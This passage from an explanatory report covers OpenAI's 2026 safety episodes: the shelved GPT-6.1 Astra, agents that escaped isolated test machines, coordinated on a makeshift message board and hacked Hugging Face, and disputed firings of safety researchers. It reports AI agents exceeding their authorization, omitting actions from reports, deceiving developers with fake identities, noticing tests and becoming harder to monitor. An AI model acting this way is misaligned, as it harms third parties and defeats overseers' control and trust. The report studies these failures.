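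Tim Marple, who worked on the investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the law should require companies to report violent threats. That would take the decision away from people with a commercial interest in it. But lawmakers would still have to set a threshold for reporting, and they would face the same problem with false alarms.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In the third case, OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026. The model was due to follow GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, and to run both ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI had built it to do harder tasks with less human help. The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation on 28 September. OpenAI confirmed it to Reuters, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*.

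OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within the task and permissions the user had given it, and the other tested whether it told the user accurately what it had done. An agent that fails both might delete files outside its task and then leave the deletion out of its report.

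Jain said that GPT-6.1 had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model would go beyond the original request without checking back for further directions. That is a serious fault in a model whose main appeal is that it can be left to work alone.

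Test results and staff concerns both seem to have contributed to the decision. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) says that researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, while Jain attributed the decision to the model's failure to meet a standard. Most likely, researchers ran the tests and reported the decline, and senior staff then judged it against a standard that OpenAI already had.

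After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment thresholds, among other precautions. It restarted one large training run only on 28 August, when the new safety and security requirements were in place. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that could block a model even from internal use. The tests show that, before the decision on GPT-6.1, OpenAI had already begun letting alignment results stop a model. They do not explain on their own why OpenAI canceled a public release, because they took place before employees could use a model.

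Senior people at OpenAI were also receptive to the researchers. Jain was a senior manager and defended the decision publicly. Altman had that same month joined Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in calling for slower AI development, so a release soon afterward would have been awkward for him. The case is therefore good evidence that test results can stop a launch at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that a junior researcher could stop one that the leaders badly wanted.

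It was still an expensive decision. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, pointed out that the decision came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected some people to dismiss the announcement as hype about how powerful the model was. Hype seems unlikely to be the main motive, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

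OpenAI never released GPT-6.1, so nobody can say what harm it would have done. The best outside evidence concerns its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. On the day of the cancellation, Britain's AI Security Institute published simulations in which Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and posted from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often appeared to know that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret. Even so, OpenAI had good reason to worry about GPT-6.1, which did worse than Astra at staying within its task.

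The institute's findings also show that "no worse than the last model" might be a low standard, since GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. Jackson's main complaint was that OpenAI had decided alone. The company planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on the faults, and outsiders had to trust it to do so safely. Jackson wanted governments to be able to assess a model and decide whether a company may release it.

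### A feeling, a rule and a test score

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. After the GPT-4o episode, it promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and less than a year and a half later, deception was one of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1. The company appears to have kept that part of its promise, although the July break-in probably influenced the decision more than the earlier postmortem did.

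The researchers' concern about GPT-6.1 was also much easier to act on. They could show that the model scored worse than the previous one, so a manager who wanted to launch anyway would have had to explain why the decline was acceptable. The GPT-4o testers could only say that something felt wrong, which was easy to answer with good numbers. The Tumbler Ridge staff could point to detailed conversations, but the company's rule let leaders accept that the conversations were disturbing and still decline to call the police.

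GPT-6.1 therefore did not test OpenAI's most demanding promise. In 2025 the company said it would block a launch because of people's impressions even if the measurements looked good, but GPT-6.1's measurements looked bad. A better test would be a model that does well on every measurement but still bothers people who have spent a week talking to it.

A dispute over a planned erotic version of ChatGPT, known as "adult mode", comes closer to that. OpenAI halted the project indefinitely after a long argument about whether it should exist. According to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*, which summarized reports in the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal, employees and investors worried about risks to minors, unhealthy emotional dependence and whether the product suited the company's mission. The company's advisers on wellbeing were "unanimous—and furious" when OpenAI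 told them in January that it was going ahead despite their concerns.

OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research first, because there was little hard data on how intimate chats with AI affect people. This is close to what a questioning attitude requires, since the company stopped to find out even though the objectors could not prove that the product would do harm. But investors were among the objectors, and a company has financial reasons to listen to investors that don't apply to a worried employee. The reports do not show whether the staff's objections would have been enough on their own.

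## The Hugging Face break-in, the staff letter and a resignation at Anthropic, 2026

In the weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in July 2026, OpenAI staff twice saw agents exchanging messages that the agents should not have been able to send. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task with little human direction. OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could hack. It ran the agents on sealed-off virtual computers that were supposed to stop them from reaching the internet or one another. It also left out some of the safeguards in its public products so that the tests would show the models' full ability.

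Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, got onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

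### What people noticed

An agent in a training run left the first message on 12 May, a note on an internal software store asking other agents for a missing file. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has not said whom that team told, if anyone.

On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Staff traced it to one of the hacking tests and found that the agents were using the software store as a message board. OpenAI's technical report records that the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

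Late on 4 July the agents overloaded the store and it went down. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline, canceled the agents' credentials and closed the routes they knew about. OpenAI resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

The advice of 27 June is easier to understand because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alarm from one may look like a sign that the test is working. But the test's purpose did not explain why agents that OpenAI had isolated from one another were communicating. The officers on USS Connecticut had a similarly plausible explanation for their bad soundings, because their depth sounder had a history of faults. The July repair also resembles that crew's response to errors in its operating limits. The crew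 corrected the errors and kept the same speed, without asking what else might be wrong.

OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' messages. But one team had seen the board in May, and the on-call responders had found it eight days before the leaders began dealing with the outage. That information did not reach the people who needed it. It is less clear whether anyone was overruled, because the published accounts record advice to let the test continue but no objections to it.

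OpenAI published its technical report and its blog post on 26 August, and accepted more blame in the post. In the report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the post, it wrote that they "should have", and admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. The post is more useful on this point because OpenAI acknowledged there that missing the warnings was a failure, not just something visible in hindsight.

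The plainest warnings were in the reasoning that OpenAI's models write out as they work. Some agents wrote that the attack was unauthorized or unethical, but nobody was reading their reasoning at the time. The company already had automatic monitors that scan such reasoning but had not run them on these tests. It estimates that the monitors it had in place by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

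Outsiders have not checked most of this account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, mostly examining what the agents did from 7 to 13 July. Their investigation did not cover the earlier incidents or OpenAI's own inquiry, so it can't establish which employees knew what in May and June.

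### How OpenAI learned of the attack

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company as a customer the next day to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI. Agents attacking OpenAI's own research computers had set off the alarm. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and called Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across OpenAI's name in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

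Once OpenAI's security staff took the July alarm seriously, they connected it to Hugging Face in about a day. That makes the earlier decision look worse, because a similar effort on 27 June might have uncovered the problem two weeks before the attack.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI had "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. Bonta blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. The state has not yet proved these allegations.

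Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, summarized the complaint as alleging that OpenAI ignored obvious signs, which is stronger than the complaint's own wording. The responders in June ignored a danger if they understood that the agents had escaped and let the test run anyway, but they missed it if they took the alarm for an ordinary side effect of a hacking test.

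The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If the figures are right, OpenAI's staff had many more chances to recognize the problem than the published timeline suggests, although some of the incidents may have been minor or happened after July.

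The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. This fits poorly with OpenAI's August report, in which OpenAI's own alarm came first and the conversation with Hugging Face then revealed the connection.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) supports his point about other labs, noting that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. But that does not answer the complaint about how OpenAI handled its own warnings.

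### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI took responsibility for the break-in, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by early August, according to Willison.

The letter said that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The tools would be technical and political. For example, a government that wanted to limit large training runs would need a way to check that companies and other countries were complying.

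The letter asked for the means to slow AI down if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. It did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, so someone who wanted to keep building at full speed for now could sign it in good conscience. CNN overstated the request when it reported that the signatories wanted the government to slow AI down.

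Some of the people who run the labs signed the letter. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* names Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as signatories. Several of Anthropic's other founders also signed, as did vice presidents at Google and Meta. According to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The day after the letter appeared, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development.

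There appears to be no public record of anyone being dismissed over the letter. A dismissal at OpenAI would have been strange, because a manager would have been punishing an employee for agreeing with the chief scientist. The Right to Warn letter two years earlier had only 13 signatories, some anonymous, but it demanded that employers give up some of their power over staff. The 2026 letter was addressed to a government and made no demands of employers. Its much larger number of signatories is good evidence of how widespread the worry had become, but weak evidence that staff now felt safe contradicting their bosses.

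Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described an emerging consensus that AI might soon need to slow down, but that no lab could slow down alone without falling behind. A lab that stops for a year may lose its lead to a less careful competitor. But the argument is weaker for short delays, and OpenAI paused some training a few weeks later without waiting for an international agreement.

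### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over the dangers of AI. He announced it in a post on X, where he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views by the time he spoke to Axios.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and staff equity there only began to vest after six, so he left with none, according to Axios' *Scoop*. He argued that this showed he wasn't trying to promote the company, since he would not gain if its valuation rose. He still held equity in OpenAI, a former employer, but a warning about the whole industry would be an odd way to raise the value of those shares. The lost equity is a good reason to think he was sincere, though it doesn't show that his warning was correct.

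He gave two main reasons for leaving. AI models were becoming harder to monitor as they improved, partly because they could often tell when someone was testing them. Companies were also racing each other, and he thought a company under that pressure would eventually cut corners in overseeing its models. He said that what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China could help people at Anthropic justify pressing ahead.

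But Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He objected to where the race was heading, and in the interview he did not describe a particular decision that he had asked managers to change. Axios called him a whistleblower, which is fair if the term covers anyone who warns the public of a danger. Unlike most whistleblowers, though, he did not reveal a hidden fact. He pointed out himself that industry leaders had already spoken publicly about the possibility of human extinction. Axios carried no reply from Anthropic, which had little to rebut because Coxon had not accused it of any specific failure.

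### What a letter can do that a team member can't

If someone on call at OpenAI on 27 June had insisted on stopping the test, she could have pointed to a single run in which the agents were doing something they should not have been able to do. A manager could have checked this and agreed within the hour. If she had been wrong, the results would have come a day or two late and some colleagues might have been annoyed with her.

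Stopping the run might not have been enough, because the repairs in early July kept the agents off the internet only briefly. It would have been more valuable for her to tell the security leaders about the message board, and to keep telling them until someone explained how isolated agents had come to share one. She would have needed the leaders' attention for that, but not a public platform.

Neither the letter nor Coxon's resignation could have prevented the break-in in this way, even if both had come earlier. The letter did not name a model, test or decision, so a manager who fully agreed with it would not have known which run to stop. Coxon's warning was slightly more specific, because he explained how racing might lead a company to weaken its oversight, but he did not identify a particular problem for managers to fix either.

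On the other hand, the person on call could not have done much about the race between companies. Her manager can stop a test but can't make a competitor in another country stop one. Coxon was mainly worried about a problem like this, which nobody at Anthropic could solve alone, so it would be unfair to fault him merely for going public with it. A letter to the government is a sensible way to raise it, and signatures from several competing companies make it harder to dismiss as one firm's attempt to hold back its rivals.

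How persuasive each warning was also depended on what people risked or gave up to make it. Most people risked very little by signing the letter once their bosses had signed, so a single signature is weak evidence of how worried that person was. Coxon gave up his job and his equity when he resigned, which made his sincerity much harder to doubt. But he could also no longer see Anthropic's test results or object in its meetings, which is the loss of influence that some lab employees in Gladstone's report had feared.

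Public statements can still be useful later to people with more power. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of an irreversible loss of control as evidence that the danger was real and urgent.

### What the companies did afterward

OpenAI explained some of its later steps, while others merely came soon after the break-in or the letter.

| Step | When | Evidence of a link |
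|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stopped the hacking test and shut down the model behind most of the attack | 20 to 25 July | Shown: this was its response to the break-in |
| OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter | Late July | Shown, but the letter committed them to no slowdown |
| OpenAI closed the team that assessed catastrophic risks | End of July | Timing only |
| Anthropic and Meta disclosed hacking by their own models | Weeks after the break-in | Timing only |
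| OpenAI paused some training on models meant for release | August | OpenAI linked it to security work after the break-in |
| OpenAI began setting rules on who can stop a run | Announced 26 August | Shown: OpenAI cited its weak response to early warnings |

The closure of OpenAI's risk team runs counter to the other evidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reported that OpenAI had divided the team's work among existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Specialists may do that work better inside the teams that build the models. But the warnings about the message board had already failed to pass from one group to another, and dividing responsibility further could make such failures more likely.

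The pause was the most expensive step. Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The company used the time to test its security and moved staff onto safety work. It also committed to "pacing capabilities when needed" to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks, though OpenAI itself decides when pacing is needed.

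The letter may have made the pause easier for OpenAI's leaders to accept, since their own chief scientist had signed it. But OpenAI cited the break-in and the abilities of its coming Astra model to explain the pause, and it had shut down the model behind the attack before the letter appeared. The break-in may not have caused the letter either. The organizers had more than 1,100 signatures by the first day, so they had quite possibly started before OpenAI's announcement a week earlier. Anthropic does not appear to have tied any decision to Coxon's departure.

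The new rules on stopping a run do the most to address what went wrong in June. When OpenAI's monitors raise one of their most severe alerts, the people on call must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June the responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. To keep it running under the new rule, they would have to show that the alert was false, much as an officer on a submarine at "all stop" has to show that it is safe to go on. The 30-minute limit applies to alerts from automatic monitors, however, and although OpenAI is also writing a procedure for employees' own concerns, like the one the team had in May, it has not set a similar deadline for answering them.

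## Disputed dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak was the technical contact inside the company for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. About a month after they published their findings, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. The dismissed employees say they were doing their jobs, and that the company punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outsiders.

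*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni published on 8 October, describes their work at the company. Korbak studied monitorability, or how well people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning. He had been investigating why it had dropped in OpenAI's newest models. Balesni tested models for behavior their developers did not want, worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable.

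Wang was a program manager on the safety team and helped lead its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. She had also coined the term "pacing", which the Pacing the Frontier letter made popular. According to Korbak and his colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed that letter.

### What OpenAI told each of them

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI did not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing.

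Korbak answers that talking to METR was his job. The investigation had no precedent at OpenAI, and the company was still working out its policies as the investigation went on. He says he tried to follow the policies as they stood, and kept in close touch with the investigators because they needed to trust what OpenAI was telling them.

Balesni wrote that he heard something similar in his exit call, when OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. He says senior people supported his work with other companies, and that he discussed it with executives and board members and kept his managers informed. He shared documents with outsiders but says he removed the sensitive details first.

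OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. Wang says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. By her account, the executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. She opened a sensitive one by mistake, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

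If Wang's account is complete, she did what the Navy asks of a sailor who makes an error, and lost her job anyway. Other employees could reasonably conclude that, after a similar mistake, they should close the message and say nothing. But her account describes one accidental click, while OpenAI says all three broke its rules more than once. Either OpenAI objects to something else she did, or it counts her continued access to the inbox as a violation in itself.

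### OpenAI's account

OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depends on. On 9 October, the day after the letter appeared, it posted a longer statement on X. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes the company as saying "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI also said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

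OpenAI gave individual reporters slightly more detail. It told NPR that the employees' mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations but gave no specific reasons. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report, OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken and how the company protects employees who raise concerns.

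OpenAI also gave reporters an internal memo by a research leader it did not name. The leader praised the three for their contributions to AI safety, strongly agreed with the recommendations in their letter, and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI says it sent the memo to staff on 7 October, a day before the researchers went public. The leader must already have seen their letter, so the memo is a reply to them, not a record of why the company had dismissed them a week earlier.

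OpenAI may have decent reasons for giving so little detail. Employers seldom discuss dismissals in public, partly because they may be sued, and it is hard to describe a leak of sensitive information without repeating some of it. Those reasons don't explain why OpenAI would give Korbak nothing in writing, as he says it did, since he presumably knows what he told METR.

### Where the accounts may overlap

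All three researchers had posted on X in September about safety or slowing down AI development. OpenAI probably did not fire them merely for holding those views, since its chief scientist and hundreds of their colleagues had signed the pacing letter.

A more plausible version of the researchers' complaint is that OpenAI objected to how much outsiders were learning from them. Korbak was helping METR investigate an embarrassing failure. Balesni was talking to people at other organizations about models becoming harder to monitor, at a time when OpenAI acknowledged in its own documents that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models. The company could honestly call those conversations mishandling of sensitive information even if the researchers honestly considered them safety work. The dispute would then be about whether the rules allowed them.

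OpenAI's statement is consistent with this. The company said the misconduct went beyond work with an evaluator, which implies that some of it took place during that work. The rest could be much more serious, or it could concern Wang's inbox.

On 1 September The Information published an article about a technique behind the Astra model that might make such models harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues say they were not the source, do not know who was, and had no reason to leak the information because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also mention a rumor inside OpenAI that they had shared a memo meant for the board, and say they had no chance to respond because nobody at the company raised it with them. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly accused them of either leak.

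### The letter to OpenAI's safety bodies

The researchers addressed their letter to three groups that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and to let its researchers keep talking openly with outside experts. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups.

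OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations, but this conceded little because the two sides were never arguing about whether openness is good in general. The most useful recommendation was the request for clear rules. The researchers insist that their conduct was normal the month before they were fired, while OpenAI says its policies were clear. If OpenAI published the policies that applied to the Hugging Face investigation in August, with the confidential parts removed, outsiders could judge at least that disagreement.

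The letter's most serious claim is that the firings have left people at OpenAI afraid to speak. Wang wrote more bluntly on X that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". The three probably heard from former colleagues, so they were in a position to know, but they also had an interest in presenting their dismissal as a threat to everyone. Forlini describes continuing controversy among OpenAI's staff, which shows that employees were arguing about the firings but doesn't establish that they were afraid.

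No survey or named account from a current employee appears to have confirmed the claim. That is weak evidence against it, because frightened employees are unlikely to give interviews. Staff behavior would be better evidence. If OpenAI's staff wrote another open letter about safety and only 40 of them signed, down from 394, that would suggest something had changed, although the second letter might also have been less persuasive.

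As of early December, none of the three appears to have sued OpenAI, and no regulator appears to have announced an inquiry into the dismissals. California's November lawsuit was about the break-in and other incidents involving OpenAI's agents. METR, which should know what Korbak told it, declined to comment to NPR on the firings.

### The agreements with outside assessors

The researchers had worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did not stop working with METR. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organizations that would examine its models from inside.

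METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. By comparison, the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had only six days at OpenAI.

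The second fear is harder to assess. On 12 September, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Altman said that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like" access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce did not receive comparable access. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI approves which staff may come, decides on any request for more access, and can ask for redactions before publication. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides equipment and workspace, but Transluce takes no other payment from it.

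The limits on assessors talking to employees matter most for employees with a concern. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors really seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the assessors had access to the company's internal Slack, where employees message one another. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

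An engineer who isn't on the approved list might believe that the monitoring records given to Apollo omit some of the worst cases. She can write to Apollo, but Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing the matter with her, so OpenAI will probably learn who she is. If they do talk, Apollo can publish what she said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. She might do better to raise the concern inside OpenAI, where she would at least know who was hearing it.

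These restrictions have some justification. Employees can be wrong, and an assessor that published a rumor as a finding would damage its own credibility as well as OpenAI's. An approved list also partly meets the letter's request for clear rules, because someone in Korbak's position would now know whether he may speak to an assessor. But OpenAI writes the list, so an employee may need the company's approval before telling an assessor about one of its failings.

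The assessors kept some useful rights in return. Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI has declined to confirm a statement, and explain how that limits its conclusions. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It can also take disputes directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive its full findings. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, so the board could learn of a problem that the public would not.

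OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but thought they fell short of Altman's pledge. It is unclear whether the dismissals influenced the terms. OpenAI may have wanted tighter control after what it saw as leaks to evaluators, or its lawyers may have insisted on similar limits anyway.

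### The executive who opposed adult mode

Nine months earlier, OpenAI had dismissed a much more senior critic, Ryan Beiermeister. She was vice president of product policy, and her team wrote rules on how people may use the company's products. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired her in early January, after a leave of absence. She had told colleagues that she opposed ChatGPT's planned adult mode. She worried it would harm users and doubted the company could keep sexual material away from teenagers.

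According to the Journal, OpenAI told Beiermeister it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She said the allegation was "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised while working there, and that she had made valuable contributions.

Her objection to adult mode looks reasonable now that OpenAI has halted the feature. But that does not settle why she was fired, because she could have been right and still have treated a colleague unfairly. Other people objected and kept their jobs, but that does not settle it either, since few of them were executives responsible for the rules.

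Her seniority probably made her objections easier to hear, because a vice president can speak to the people who decide on a product, but it did not protect her job. A senior critic can also be a bigger obstacle to a launch than a junior one, which gives a company more reason to want her gone. But executives also manage people and have more disputes with colleagues, so they are more likely to attract a complaint unrelated to safety.

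The dispute over Beiermeister is simpler in one respect than the October cases because the question is whether she discriminated against a colleague, which nobody argues is part of a policy executive's job. In Korbak's case, the two sides may agree on what he did but disagree about whether it was wrong.

### Telling retaliation from enforcement

A manager who wants to get rid of a critic will rarely write that down, and an employee who was fired after breaking a rule may sincerely believe there was another reason. A company can also fire someone both for breaking a rule and for being a critic. Suppose 20 employees broke a rule by sending similar documents to an outside evaluator, and the company fired only the two whose work had embarrassed it. Those two would still have their jobs if their work had not embarrassed the company.

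American courts often require a worker who claims retaliation to show first that she did something the law protects, that her employer then punished her, and that there is some reason to connect the two. The employer then gives a lawful reason for its action, and the worker tries to prove that this reason is a pretext. Balesni used the same idea when he called the firings "pretextual". Outsiders cannot order a company to produce its internal messages, as a court can, so at present they have only the two sides' statements.

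Written reasons would help most if OpenAI recorded them before the dispute became public. For example, a September note listing three messages that Korbak sent to METR, and the rule each one broke, would be hard to dismiss as an excuse made up afterward. If OpenAI had recorded only a loss of trust, the researchers' suspicions would look much better founded. Wang's case is probably the easiest of the three to check, because the company's email records should show how many of the executive's messages she opened, when she reported it, and whether she had asked IT to remove her access.

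OpenAI's treatment of comparable violations would show whether it applied its rules evenly. The October dismissals would look like ordinary enforcement if, for example, it had fired a product engineer in the spring for sending similar material to a business partner, but not if other staff had shared as much with METR in August and received only a reminder of the rules. OpenAI has published no information about how it treated comparable violations, and even its managers might find it hard to decide which past cases were comparable.

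The timing of the dismissals has attracted the most attention. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a column written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, points out that OpenAI fired the three two days after its president signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but it is not strong evidence about motive, because a company that wanted to punish its staff for helping evaluators and avoid consequences would more likely have waited a few weeks.

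The date the investigation began would be more informative. If it began just after The Information's article, OpenAI was probably looking for a leaker and may have found other conduct in the process. If it began soon after one of the three contradicted an executive about monitorability, there would be more reason to suspect retaliation. The same question came up over Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024.

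Koch also argues that OpenAI does not deserve the benefit of the doubt, because it was slow to disclose other incidents involving its agents and kept at least one quiet for weeks. Koch and the other two are not neutral, since they help AI whistleblowers. The record they cite is still a fair reason to want proof, though it doesn't show that OpenAI is lying about these particular people.

### Why a justified dismissal can still silence people

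Even if OpenAI is right and Korbak told METR something he should have kept to himself, a colleague who also talks to evaluators would hear only that he lost his job over how he communicated with them. She wouldn't know which message led to his dismissal, so she couldn't tell whether her own messages were acceptable. Her safest course would be to write to evaluators less often and say less. She may also stop mentioning doubts that she was free to share.

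She would react differently if she knew he had, for example, sent METR the code for an unreleased model. She has never done that and does not intend to, so she would learn nothing from his dismissal about the risk of reporting a bad test result. The harm comes largely from the missing explanation and falls mostly on careful people, since reckless ones were already paying little attention to the rules.

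OpenAI cannot avoid these disputes by never dismissing anyone who has raised a concern. Employees whose jobs were at risk for other reasons could easily protect themselves by criticizing the company. Safety researchers also handle some of OpenAI's most sensitive secrets, and rivals and foreign governments would welcome a group of people exempt from the rules on secrecy.

But the company could explain more without publishing anyone's personnel file. It could give employees facing dismissal the specific allegations in writing and let them respond before it decides. It could also tell the remaining staff, with examples, what kinds of information they may share with an evaluator and whom to ask when they are unsure. Employees would then have some way to tell, before sending a message, whether it could get them fired.

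## Company policies and laws for employees who report dangers

Company policy and the law may each protect an employee from being fired for reporting a danger. The policy usually covers more kinds of concern than the law does, but the company can change it. If the law covers her concern, she can go to court.

### What the companies publish

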